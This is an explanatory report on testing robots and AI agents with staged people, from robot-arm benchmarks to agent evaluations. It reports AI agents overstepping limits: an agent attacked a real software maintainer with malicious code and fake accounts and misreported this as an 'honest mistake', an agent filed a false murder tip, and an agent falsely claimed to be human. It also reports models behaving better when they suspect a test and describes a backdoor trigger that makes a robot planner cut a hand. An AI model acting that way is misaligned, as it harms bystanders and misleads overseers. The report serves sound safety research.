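HARP-Bench, the simulated test mentioned earlier, covers 37 tasks for robot arms. Zhou and colleagues divide what people do near a robot into four kinds:

| Kind of activity | Example of what the person does | What the robot should do | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cueing | Carries a plate towards a closed microwave | Open the door | 7 |
| Contribution | Stacks one of the bowls | Stack what is left | 10 |
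| Interruption | Picks up a bowl the robot is about to grasp, inspects it and puts it back | Back away, wait, and carry on from the bowl's new position | 10 |
| Co-presence | Does unrelated work at the same table | Finish the job without touching the person | 10 |

The same ten jobs appear in the contribution, interruption and co-presence versions, so a tester can hold the job constant and change only what the person does. In the bowl-stacking job, the best learned model succeeded in 93 of 100 runs when a simulated person worked nearby. It succeeded in 32 runs when the person inspected one of the bowls halfway through, and in two when the person helped with the stacking.

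In the interruption scenes, the simulator starts the person's movement based on the position of the robot's gripper, so the interruption comes at the same point in the task whether the robot is slow or fast. A human confederate would have to judge that moment by eye.

### High scores and safe behaviour

Zhou and colleagues tested two vision-language-action models, π0 and SmolVLA, and two smaller imitation-learning models, ACT and Diffusion Policy. They trained the models on 300 demonstrations of each task, with the simulated person present, and then ran each model 100 times per task. Any contact with the person made the run a failure.

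For comparison, the researchers wrote two expert programs that read object positions directly from the simulator. One also received the person's position and current activity, while the other received no information about the person. The table gives the share of successful runs.

| Controller | Cueing | Contribution | Interruption | Co-presence | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with full information | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
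| Expert without information about the person | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| π0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| ACT | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| SmolVLA | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The first row shows that the tasks are possible, and the second shows which of them depend on noticing the person. An expert that ignored the person almost never completed an interruption task, but it finished 97% of the co-presence runs without touching anyone. The simulated person was therefore seldom in the way in the co-presence scenes, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a robot avoids people.

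The learned models still did badly in the co-presence scenes. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained ACT only on recordings without people. It succeeded in 42% of runs with nobody nearby and 14% with a person working nearby. Since the person rarely blocked the expert's path, much of this drop probably occurred because ACT had not been trained on camera images containing people. Training on recordings that included people raised the success rate with a person nearby to 19%.

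Handovers were the hardest task. No learned model managed to put an object in the person's hand in 100 attempts, or to take a kitchen knife that the person held out.

A more successful model was not reliably a safer one:

| Controller | Successful runs | Runs with a collision | Average closest distance | Time spent within 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with full information | 99% | 0% | 15.8 cm | 5.7% |
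| Expert without information about the person | 48% | 29.9% | 12.6 cm | 9.4% |
| π0 | 19% | 20.7% | 9.5 cm | 8.8% |
| ACT | 10% | 10.2% | 13.3 cm | 8.0% |
| Diffusion Policy | 9% | 17.4% | 12.0 cm | 9.5% |
| SmolVLA | 6% | 21.4% | 10.4 cm | 9.3% |

π0 succeeded about twice as often as ACT and also hit the person about twice as often. It hit the person slightly more often than it finished the job. But safety and success do not simply trade off. Among the four learned models, SmolVLA had both the fewest successes and the most collisions, and the fully informed expert did better than all of them on both. The 10 cm limit is the researchers' own choice and does not come from a safety standard.

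A robot can also have a low collision rate because it hardly does anything. *SAFESTAGE* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports how often the robot finishes the job, breaks a safety condition, finishes safely, and finishes unsafely. Its 97 simulated tasks involve hazards to objects, such as a coffee can that a bottle is leaning on, but the method would also suit tests around people. The simulation keeps running for five seconds after the robot finishes to show whether anything topples or rolls away, since a robot could avoid touching a person and still leave a knife balanced on the edge of the counter beside them.

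### Thirty runs with a real person

Zhou and colleagues also tested one of the tasks, clearing objects from a table into a bin, with a real robot arm and person. The person played the same role as the simulated person but chose the exact timing and movements. The researchers used ACT, which is not a vision-language-action model. They ran each combination 30 times with the objects in different places.

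| Training data from the simulator | Robot alone | Person helps | Person interrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without people | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| With a person doing the same thing | Not run | 0.33 | 0.00 |

Retraining raised the number of successes from four to ten when the person helped. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight, so the result is encouraging but far from settled. Retraining made no difference when the person took away the object the robot was reaching for.

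Zhou and colleagues partly attribute the interruption result to the difficulty of moving from simulation to a real robot. That may be true, but ACT could barely do the job even in simulation, where the version trained on all 37 tasks completed it in one run out of 100. Simulating the person better would not have helped much with this failure.

The real trials measured only whether the robot finished the job. The researchers left out co-presence because their equipment could not precisely measure the distance between the arm and the person. The collision rates above therefore all come from simulation, and the results with real people cannot confirm them.

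### A person with a workflow

In *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, with a real person in every trial. They had trained the models on 164 hours of their own recordings, in which one person worked with a pair of robot arms that a second person steered using a headset and hand controllers.

The person at the table is a confederate with one of three roles. A collaborator works on the same task as the robot, for instance by handing it a duster. A coworker does a separate part of the work in the same space. A supervisor points to the object the robot should pick up or the place to put it.

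When the researchers gave people only a general instruction, such as to clean a shelf together, every pair divided the work differently, so they drew up a "task workflow", a diagram of who does what and which steps must come before others. In the shelf task, the confederate hands the robot the duster and lifts the objects off one shelf. The robot dusts that shelf, the confederate clears the other one, and the robot dusts it and returns the duster.

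A trial counts as a success only if the robot meets three criteria at every step:

- It completes the physical action, such as putting the can in the bin.
- It follows the workflow, for instance by waiting until the shelf is clear or by choosing the container the person pointed to.
- It does not touch the person or anything the person is holding.

The researchers chose six tasks and ran each model 20 times on each, always with the same confederate. They fixed the details in advance. In the waste-sorting task, for example, the confederate picked up four items in a set order that changed from trial to trial. π0.5 did better than GR00T, with these results:

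| Task | What the confederate does | Successes in 20 trials (π0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Table serving | Lays a napkin on a tray while the robot holds up the dishes | 19 |
| Shelf cleaning | Clears each shelf for the robot to dust | 9 |
| Waste sorting | Sorts bottles while the robot sorts cans | 13 |
| Box packaging | Packs one box while the robot packs another | 17 |
| Donut serving | Points to one of four donuts | 19 |
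| Food storage | Points to one of four containers | 14 |

The scores are hard to compare across tasks because some tasks have more steps, and one mistake fails the whole trial. Shelf cleaning has four steps for the robot, and it scored 45%. It would get that score if it did each step correctly 82% of the time, independently of the others.

Song and colleagues also trained both models on recordings of the same tasks without a second person, except for the two collaborator tasks, which need a partner. The models trained on recordings with people did clearly better when they had to share space, because they had learned to pull back. On the donut task, π0.5 did about equally well either way. The instruction already gave the donut's position (for example, "the third from the left"), so the robot could succeed without understanding the gesture. The food-storage instruction also named the container,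 although the gesture seemed to help there. Leaving the position out of the instruction would test pointing more directly.

The researchers then counted "conflict events" in the videos, in which the confederate's arm entered the area where the robot was working. π0.5 pulled back in all 92 of them. GR00T pulled back in about 102 of 110 and collided in the rest. Here, unlike in HARP-Bench, the model with more successes was also the safer one. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but the training may explain the difference. The people who steered HABIT's robot were told to retreat whenever a collision was close, so a model that copied them well learned both to do the job and to give way.

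### When people act before their cue

The workflow solved one problem, but it also led people to start the next step early, from memory. For instance, the person steering the robot might move the arm towards a donut before the confederate had pointed to it.

When two people coordinate in ways the cameras do not record, the recording looks like good teamwork, but a model cannot learn from it when to act. The arm starts moving without a visible prompt, so the model may learn to do the same or to respond to some irrelevant detail. Song and colleagues therefore made a rule, which they call "reactive interaction", that each person may act only after seeing what the other has done and that neither may use unrecorded signals, such as a quiet word.

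A related fault remained even when both people waited properly. In early recordings, the confederate pointed right after the instruction, and the trained robot began moving before seeing any gesture. The researchers then had confederates wait for varying times, up to 30 seconds, before pointing, and the retrained robot would wait as long as four minutes.

How people steered the robot during training also affected safety. In an early version of a waste-sorting task, the operator stopped the arm when the confederate came close but left it where it was. The robot trained on these demonstrations often hit the confederate. After the researchers told operators to draw the arm back, the robot learned to do so.

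The rule applies to making the recordings, but testers need a similar one. After a few dozen trials, a confederate knows where the arm will go next. If they wait for it to pass, the conflict never happens, and the robot appears to have avoided them. Robot developers have made this mistake before, unknowingly learning to keep out of their robots' way.

Counting conflicts helps reveal whether the confederate treated the models differently. In waste sorting, the confederate's arm crossed the robot's workspace 43 times with π0.5 and 47 times with GR00T, so the two models faced about the same test. In box packaging, the counts were 49 and 63. That gap may come from something like a difference in how quickly the robots worked, but it could also arise if the confederate gave one robot more room. A tester could reduce this risk by tying the confederate's movement to the robot's, as HARP-Bench does.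 For example, the confederate could move when a light comes on to show that the gripper has crossed a line. It would also help if the confederate did not know which model was running.

### New clothes and new people

A robot trained with a few people may rely on details of their appearance. Song and colleagues repeated the six tasks with the usual confederate wearing colours the model had never seen, and then with new confederates of different builds. Three people took part in these tests, and for each task one of them was the usual confederate. Their heights and weights were 162 cm and 57 kg, 180 cm and 77 kg, and 170 cm and 120 kg.

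π0.5's average success rate fell from 75.8% to 65.0% with new clothes and to 64.2% with new people. That is roughly one extra failure in every nine trials. Most of the extra failures were slips and missed grasps, and the robot went on giving way to people about as well as before. The exception was pointing, which the robots misread more often when a new person did it.

Body shape may have been the reason, but a new person also moves at a different speed and holds their arm differently when they point, and two newcomers per task are too few to separate these effects. Faces made little difference. When the researchers blurred them in the training recordings and reran the tests, no task's result changed by more than one success in 20.

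The robot was also tested on waste sorting with two people at the table, although it had practised with only one. It avoided a collision in 44 of 46 conflicts. Both collisions happened when the two people moved at once, which is common in a kitchen. The test was small, but it exposed a weakness that 20 more trials with the usual confederate would not have shown.

### Attacks on robots that take instructions

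Confederates in these tests cooperate with the robot, whereas a red team deliberately looks for ways to make it dangerous. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) sorts the known attacks by when they happen. During training, an attacker can slip corrupted examples into the data so that a particular object or word later triggers a hidden behaviour (a "backdoor"). Once the robot is in use, an attacker can give it misleading instructions, put a specially printed pattern in view of its camera, physically interfere with it or make it freeze mid-task.

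Chatbots are vulnerable to some of the same attacks, but a robot's mistakes are harder to undo. A filter can delete a harmful sentence before anyone reads it, while a safeguard on a moving arm may have only milliseconds to work. An early error can also affect a long series of later movements.

The attack that attracted the most attention in 2026 came from *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025), a paper accepted at IROS, a large robotics conference. *MuTRAP* used a single arm on a wheeled base, a toy knife and a toy hand. *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* (Koetsier, 2026) presented the attack as a hacked robot stabbing a "human" hand, although the robot was not a humanoid.

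They attacked the planner, a language model that turns a request into a list of steps. They trained a small add-on so that the planner behaved normally until a certain nonsense word appeared in the request. In the demonstration, someone added the word to a request to serve an apple. The planner then produced steps for the robot to put the apple on the cutting board, pick up the knife and cut the hand. An attacker would need access to the add-on's training or training data, but not to the robot or the main language model.

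The "near-100%" success rate in Koetsier's summary refers to written plans. Across seven language models, the trigger word produced the harmful plan between 97.3% and 100% of the time. The physical demonstration showed that a robot could carry out such a plan, but it has no separate success rate.

The toy hand was a sensible substitute because the planner had already chosen the hand as its target, and a more lifelike one would hardly have changed the result. But the test could not show how badly a person would have been hurt, or whether a force limit would have stopped the arm in time. Using a hand with a force sensor could show both. A confederate can safely play the person who says the word, but not the person who gets cut.

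Free-ranging testers are good at finding weaknesses like the cardboard box that fooled the Marines' detector, but they are less likely to find a backdoor like this one, which ordinary requests almost never set off. When Al Nahian and colleagues gave the planner ten trigger words, other unfamiliar words produced the harmful plan in up to 2.5% of cases. At a rate of 2.5%, 100 tries with random words would have a 92% chance of exposing the fault. A tester could run them on the planner alone, with little effort, before anyone stands next to the arm.

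Other attacks target the robot's sense of touch. In an experiment described in Laskov's *Attack on a robot's hands* (2026), researchers placed small magnetic tags near the touch sensors in a robot's hand, which made it drop or crush objects. They tried this on a small arm and on the Unitree G1, a humanoid. A person taking a glass from the robot, or holding its hand for support, depends on the same kind of sensor. To test those situations, the tester should use an artificial hand in place of the person's, as Chen and colleagues used a mannequin for the baby in their test of dangerous instructions.

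### Humanoids that react to people

Companies are now selling humanoids for work near people, and most of the public evidence comes from the companies themselves. In September 2026 Agility Robotics presented Digit 5, a robot designed to work close to people, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). It can repeatedly lift up to 50 pounds (23 kg). When it detects a person, it moves out of the way, stops or sits down, as Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*. In Agility's promotional video, the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner.

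Sitting down makes sense for a machine on two legs, which may fall on somebody if it simply switches off. It also takes time. Suppose the robot needs two seconds to notice a person and get down, and the person walks at 1.4 metres per second. The robot then has to detect them 2.8 metres away. Somebody who appears from behind a corner at 1.5 metres will reach it in just over a second, while it is still moving. (The two seconds are an invented figure.)

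The video is a staged scene with a confederate, much like the blind corner in Google's walking tests, but one filmed encounter cannot show how often the robot fails. A buyer would want to know how many times the company had people walk round that corner, from what distance and at what speed, and how often the robot reacted too late. The company should use a soft dummy for the closest encounters and also test the robot with people who are harder to recognise, such as someone crouching behind a pallet or carrying a box that hides their upper body.

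Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, described a "safe motion system" that responds according to the kind of human presence it detects. If this system works separately from the software that does the robot's job, testers can examine it on its own, and the results should still hold when the robot learns a new task. HABIT's robots use the same learned model to yield and to sort rubbish, so testers would have to check the yielding again after every retraining.

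Koetsier (2026, *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*) expects humanoids to work outside cages within 18 months and says that safety standards are far from ready. He quotes Erikk Cass of iMerit, who thinks that humanoid makers are about ten years behind self-driving car companies in collecting and learning from failures. iMerit sells data services to AI developers, so Cass has an interest in making this claim. But he describes homes as having children, pets, clutter and changing light, which the published tests generally leave out. HABIT took place in one room with adult staff, and HARP-Bench's simulated people stayed at a table.

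Tests should also measure false alarms. A warehouse robot that sat down for every passer-by, or for a coat on a hook, would get little done, and its owner would have a reason to make it less sensitive. The tester should have people walk past the robot at a safe distance as well as towards it, and count how often it stops unnecessarily at the sensitivity setting the warehouse will use.

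## What changes when the system under test is an AI agent that may suspect a test?

An AI agent without a body can still affect people by sending them messages, spending money or changing software they rely on. Unlike braking software, an agent built on a large language model may conclude during a task that the tester made up the person it is dealing with. This can change what the agent does next, so the tester has to consider how the scene looks to the agent.

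### An office shop and its customers

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company, which develops the Claude models, worked with the evaluation firm Andon Labs to have Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The customers were mostly employees, who knew that an AI ran the shop and had no script. According to Anthropic, some of them goaded the agent, nicknamed Claudius, into selling goods, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. The shop lost money, and at one point Claudius claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

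Claudius did not reliably learn from advice. An employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius said it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

For the second phase, the companies installed a newer model and added a second agent, "Seymour Cash", as chief executive to set goals and approve strategies. The Decoder reports that the shop became profitable and that weeks of negative margins largely ended. Because the companies made both changes together, it is unclear which one helped.

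The profit also depended on how hard the customers tried. When *The Wall Street Journal* hosted a version of the shop in its newsroom, reporters talked it into giving away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5. One reporter forged board papers that suspended the chief executive's powers. The shop ended up more than $1,000 in the red. These customers found a weakness that ordinary shopping had not exposed. They behaved more like the covert testers who choose each move as they go than like a track crew. The loss was small, and everyone who dealt with the shop knew what it was.

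The shop is one of several tests of this kind from Andon Labs. IntuitionLabs also lists a simulated vending business, an AI-run radio station, and Butter-Bench, in which a language model controls a robot that delivers items.

### A cyber test that reached a stranger

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, set agents a "capture the flag" challenge, in which each agent had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. It left the internet connected so the agents could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

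In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the company's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods, which failed. It then concluded that the target system got software from GitHub, a code-sharing site, and picked a project there whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model submitted a change containing malicious code, emailed the maintainer and used fake accounts to press for approval. An outside developer examined the code and posted a warning. The model called the problem an "honest mistake"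 and appeared to correct it, then tried to put the malicious code back. It stopped only when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

The maintainer refused the change, and UK AISI found no resulting harm, but it thought that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. The maintainer and the developer both refused, as a confederate would in a staged test so that the tester could see whether the agent accepts a refusal. But they were bystanders who had to work out for themselves that they were under attack. AISI's security team noticed on 28 July, three days after the first of these actions, because data was leaving through the anonymity network Tor. It shut down every run within an hour of the alert.

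The test was partly at fault. Some instructions mistakenly ruled out the part of the network that the intended solution required, and Mythos 5 attacked that part anyway in seven of ten such runs. But agents also exceeded their limits in runs with correct instructions. AISI had not told them to leave real people alone, because it had not thought this necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make them act as their developers intend.

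### Replaying the attack with different facts

AISI then investigated whether Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer because it mistook a real person for part of the exercise. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went back to the moment before the model submitted the malicious code. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers added to this summary up to 16 statements that said or implied that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another AI model, without internet access, made up the replies from GitHub and other services.

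After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when the researchers asked it directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but its behaviour did not change. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, including runs in which it only prepared the next step. When the researchers also added a section that told it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

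Prohibiting the harm worked far better than giving the agent the facts that should have made a prohibition unnecessary. This is a serious weakness in an agent that deals with the public, because nobody can list in advance every person it should not harm. Testers also should not rely on interviewing the model, since in the replay Mythos 5 could describe the harm correctly and still cause it.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. This result partly depends on what the models were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in three models (Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5).

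Mythos 5's reasons for thinking the maintainer was fake were often poor. In 90% of its answers, it pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human developers keep in their projects. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation. In 17%, it argued that a genuine exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider, so the outsider must be part of the exercise. Every invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning", but acknowledge that their evidence comes largely from what the models wrote about themselves.

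### A false tip about a murder

Another Claude model contacted the police during a much more ordinary job. Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. On 18 July 2026, it reached a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders and submitted a form in which it said it might have information about one of them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

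The site's records marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the police, who learned of it 81 days later. Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of a sensitive form among four kinds of unintended action and judges the real-world impact of all of them to be minimal. In this case, that was partly because the spam filter caught the tip. A more convincing one could have taken up a detective's time or given a family false hope.

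The task made something like this likely, because an agent that fills in forms on enough random pages will eventually fill in one that somebody acts on.

### What an isolated copy would have prevented

For the Philadelphia task, Anthropic could have saved a copy of the police page on a computer with no outside connection. Claude could have completed the same form and pressed the same button, which would have given the researchers the same evidence of a false tip without sending anything to the police.

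AISI should have staged more of its test. It could have hosted an invented project on a local copy of GitHub, with a confederate as the maintainer. The confederate could have questioned the code, refused it, and finally written that they were a real person and wanted the messages to stop. Every model would have faced the same refusals at the same points, which the real maintainer could not have ensured. AISI gave agents internet access so they could download tools, but a local store of approved tools would have met much of that need.

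An isolated copy protects the stranger but doesn't change the agent's behaviour, and the isolation can fail. Anthropic found four other incidents in which Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left it connected. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four.

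A tester should therefore try to reach the outside world from inside the test system before each session and confirm that nothing responds. Monitoring the session as it runs also helps. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company now uses software that blocks an action and alerts a person when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. UK AISI now holds that the environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026).

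Isolating a test makes it less realistic. An agent may suspect a test if its copy of GitHub has only a few hundred projects, or if a maintainer replies only during office hours.

### How researchers measure suspicion

Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, right or wrong, that somebody is testing it. The simplest way to look for it is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they act. Researchers usually have another AI model do this with a scoring guide. The guide in *Value Leakage* (2026) distinguishes a passing thought that "this might be a test" from confident recognition, and also counts remarks about being in a sandbox or simulated environment as evaluation awareness. That last rule would be a poor fit for a cyber exercise, where the model may only be describing the simulated network it has permission to attack.

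Researchers can also ask the model afterwards what the session was for. In 100 simulated cyber scenarios, AISI found that Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs. When asked afterwards, it identified an alignment test in 45% of its answers. The question may have prompted some of those answers, so the 45% may overstate how often the model suspected a test while it worked. The 2% is probably too low, because a model can recognise a test without writing it down. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that models that do not write out their reasoning mention a test less than 1% of the time, but do not obviously behave as if they were unaware of it.

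*EvalDetectBench* measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked to, by having it read records of tests and of real use and judge which are which. The score, called AUROC, is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. On an earlier set of 1,000 records from 61 sources, the best of nine leading models scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on records of agents at work. Models have probably improved since.

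Another method examines the model's internal activity instead of its own words. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes training a simple classifier, called a probe, on the internal activity of six models. The probe could tell test prompts from real-use prompts in all six, with an AUROC above 0.7. This shows that the models process the two kinds of prompt differently, but not that the difference affects what they do.

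### Why good behaviour under suspicion proves little

In the 100 scenarios, AISI gave each model a cyber challenge and a summary of failed attempts, and counted how often it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The last column gives the main reason each model wrote down in the runs where it held back.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
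| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 didn't attack mostly because the attack looked too difficult. An easier target might have changed its score. Opus 4.8 often ran out of room for its long reasoning before the test ended, so its score may be too low.

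Before release, Anthropic had tested Mythos 5 and rated its behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, and nothing in the tests suggested misconduct this severe. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had never tried a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of reality and simulation.

The newer Claude models look much safer than Mythos 5. They were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test, and models that suspected one generally did not attack. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised the test.

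An example with invented figures shows how large the effect could be. Suppose two models both attack in 20% of runs when they don't suspect a test and never attack when they do. The older model suspects a test in half of its test runs, so testers record attacks in 10%. The newer one suspects a test in 95%, so testers record attacks in 1%. Testers would report a tenfold improvement, but if both models suspect a test in only 1% of real runs, both would attack in 19.8% of them.

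Suspicion can also make a result look worse than it should, because a model that thinks the victim is imaginary may do things it would not do to a real person. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that its tools' replies were made up, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack outside a simulation. Anthropic had the same difficulty with its simulated replica of the PyPI incident. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions there less often than Mythos 5, and only after stating that the environment was simulated.

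Yet harmful results are still evidence, because models sometimes judge real surroundings to be simulated too. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that a model reasoned about being in a simulation in 0.76% of its real internal work. They recommend that testers treat harmful actions as important evidence even when the model has written that nothing is real. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is much weaker evidence, because the suspicion may have caused it.

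### What gives away a staged physical scene

These measurements all come from models that read text and operate software, so they do not show how often a robot's model suspects a test. But staged physical scenes contain many possible cues. In the hazard tests described earlier, the baby was a mannequin, the cigarette was unlit and a supervisor stood by with an emergency stop. The request itself can also be a cue, since few real people ask a robot to hand a knife to a baby. Other possible cues include a pedestrian dummy that never looks at the car and a confederate who walks the same line 30 times in an afternoon.

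Many current robot models probably cannot use such cues the way Mythos 5 did. Models like ACT learn to copy movements and do not write out reasoning about why someone is at the table. They may still behave differently in a staged scene because it looks unfamiliar, just as π0.5 failed more often when the confederate wore new clothes. A change in behavior is therefore not enough to show that such a model suspects a test.

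Suspicion is more plausible in a robot whose planner is a language model, which interprets the request and decides on the steps. Researchers could measure it with the arm disconnected, which would let them use realistic images of people without putting anyone in danger. They could give the planner the same request with an image of a real baby and then with one of a mannequin, and compare the plans. They could repeat the comparison with the supervisor in and out of view, and ask the planner afterwards what it thought the session was. If the planner refused the knife request only when the supervisor was visible, its good behaviour in the laboratory would be weak evidence of how it would behave in a kitchen.

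### Hiding a test without lying about it

Testers have reason to conceal a test from an agent, because they want to know what it does when it thinks the consequences are real. An agent that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, as airport screeners did when they could recognise the people testing them. The most direct remedy is to remove the cues that reveal a test, which is why AISI is working on more realistic simulations.

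Lying to the model is riskier. If testers routinely tell models that invented people are real, a model has less reason to believe the same statement when it is true. The replay with Mythos 5 came close to this problem, because a tester would also write "the maintainer is a real person" in a fake scene. Operators may one day need to give an agent that message in an emergency. False statements also make failures harder to interpret. In the four incidents with the faulty set-up, Claude's instructions said that it had no internet access, which made its belief in a simulation more understandable, even though it went on to disregard strong evidence against it. A lie could also wrong the model itself, but only if models have interests of some kind.

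Testers can hide a lot without lying. They can tell an agent that some of its sessions are tests without saying which, and that it must treat everyone it meets as real unless an operator confirms otherwise. Airport screeners similarly know that covert tests happen but not when.

This still involves some deception, because a copy of a police website with the police logo is itself a kind of false statement. Testers could limit the damage by keeping one channel, such as signed messages from the operator, free of falsehoods. A confederate could then pretend to be a software maintainer, and the agent would still have good reason to believe a signed message that a person is real.

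## How realistic must a staged person be, and how many trials are enough?

A staged person needs to be realistic only in the ways that can change what the machine does. The tester should consider whether the person looks right to the sensors, whether they move and react as people do, and whether they have believable reasons for their actions. Reasons make no difference to braking software, but they probably matter most to an AI agent that deals with people by message.

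### Real bodies, unreal falls

A staged person can look realistic but move unrealistically. Fall detectors, which raise an alarm when someone living alone collapses, are a good example. Developers mostly test them on falls acted out by volunteers, who look right to a camera because they have real bodies. *OmniFall* (Schneider, Marinov and colleagues, 2025) trained a video model on staged falls and tested it on videos of genuine accidents. It scored the model with F1, which combines the share of falls the model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct (100 is perfect). When trained on the largest staged collection, the model scored 93.0 on new staged falls and 52.3 on real ones. With another collection, the score dropped from 100 to 58.8. Acting explains only part of these drops, since many of the accidents also happened outdoors and were filmed with a moving camera.

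The acting itself causes errors. Junca and Junca (2026), in *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell*, had Gemini 3.8 Flash judge thermal video of 414 falls acted by six adults. The model missed 135 falls, and in 87 of those it described a deliberate movement such as crouching or sitting down. The performers usually got up within seconds. The model recognised 77% of the falls when the performer was still on the floor at the end of the clip, and 62% when the performer was already up. Asking performers to stay down would take almost no extra effort.

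Actors also hesitate before they drop. *Unrepresentative video data* (2018) compared acted collapses with real falls on YouTube and found that only seven of the acted ones were realistic, while 41 were closer to ordinary non-fall movements.

The opposite failure is to move correctly but look wrong. Schneider and colleagues also generated 12,000 video clips with an AI model. The figures tended to smile as they fell until the researchers asked for startled or panicked faces. The smiles would affect a detector that uses faces but not one that tracks only the body's outline.

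A staged scene can also look and move correctly while its participants lack a real reason to act as they do. In the Austin parking lot, school buses could show Waymo's cars real flashing lights, but the buses had no traffic to rejoin. Similarly, a confederate has little reason to listen to a story they already know by heart.

### Confederates who know the script

The psychologists Anna Kuhlen and Susan Brennan reviewed conversation experiments in which a confederate took the place of an ordinary speaker or listener. They argue that confederates often know more than their role allows, and that a script stops them from adapting to the other person.

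Two nearly identical experiments show how extra knowledge can affect results. In 1987, Brown and Dell had people retell short stories in which a character used either an obvious tool or an unusual one, such as an ice pick for a stabbing. Some listeners had a picture that showed the tool. Speakers mentioned unusual tools more often than obvious ones, but whether the listener had the picture made no difference. Brown and Dell concluded that speakers consider a particular listener's needs only as an afterthought.

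Their listeners, however, were two confederates who heard the same stories over 80 sessions and knew them better than the speakers did. In 2002 Lockridge and Brennan used listeners who had never heard the stories. This time, speakers mentioned the unusual tool more often, and earlier in the sentence, when the listener had no picture. The earlier confederates had probably shown in small ways that they needed no help. But nobody measured their reactions, and the two results come from separate experiments.

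Recorded speech creates a different problem because listeners are not in a conversation with the speaker. People get used to a partner's name for an object, and they take longer to find the object if that partner suddenly uses a new name. A newcomer who uses the new name causes no such delay. When the psychologist Sarah Brown-Schmidt played recordings of the same words and voices, listeners no longer treated the two speakers differently. Waymo's recorded pedestrians have a similar limitation.

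Hiding the confederate's role seems to matter less, at least in studies of ordinary conversation. In one experiment, 47% of subjects correctly identified their partner as a confederate when offered money for a right answer, but the researchers found no difference between these subjects' results and everyone else's. Kuhlen and Brennan therefore care more about what the confederate knows than about the disguise. This priority also suits tests of machines, where everyone may know that the scene is staged. For example, a walker who has met the same robot many times may move too soon, as HABIT's operators did.

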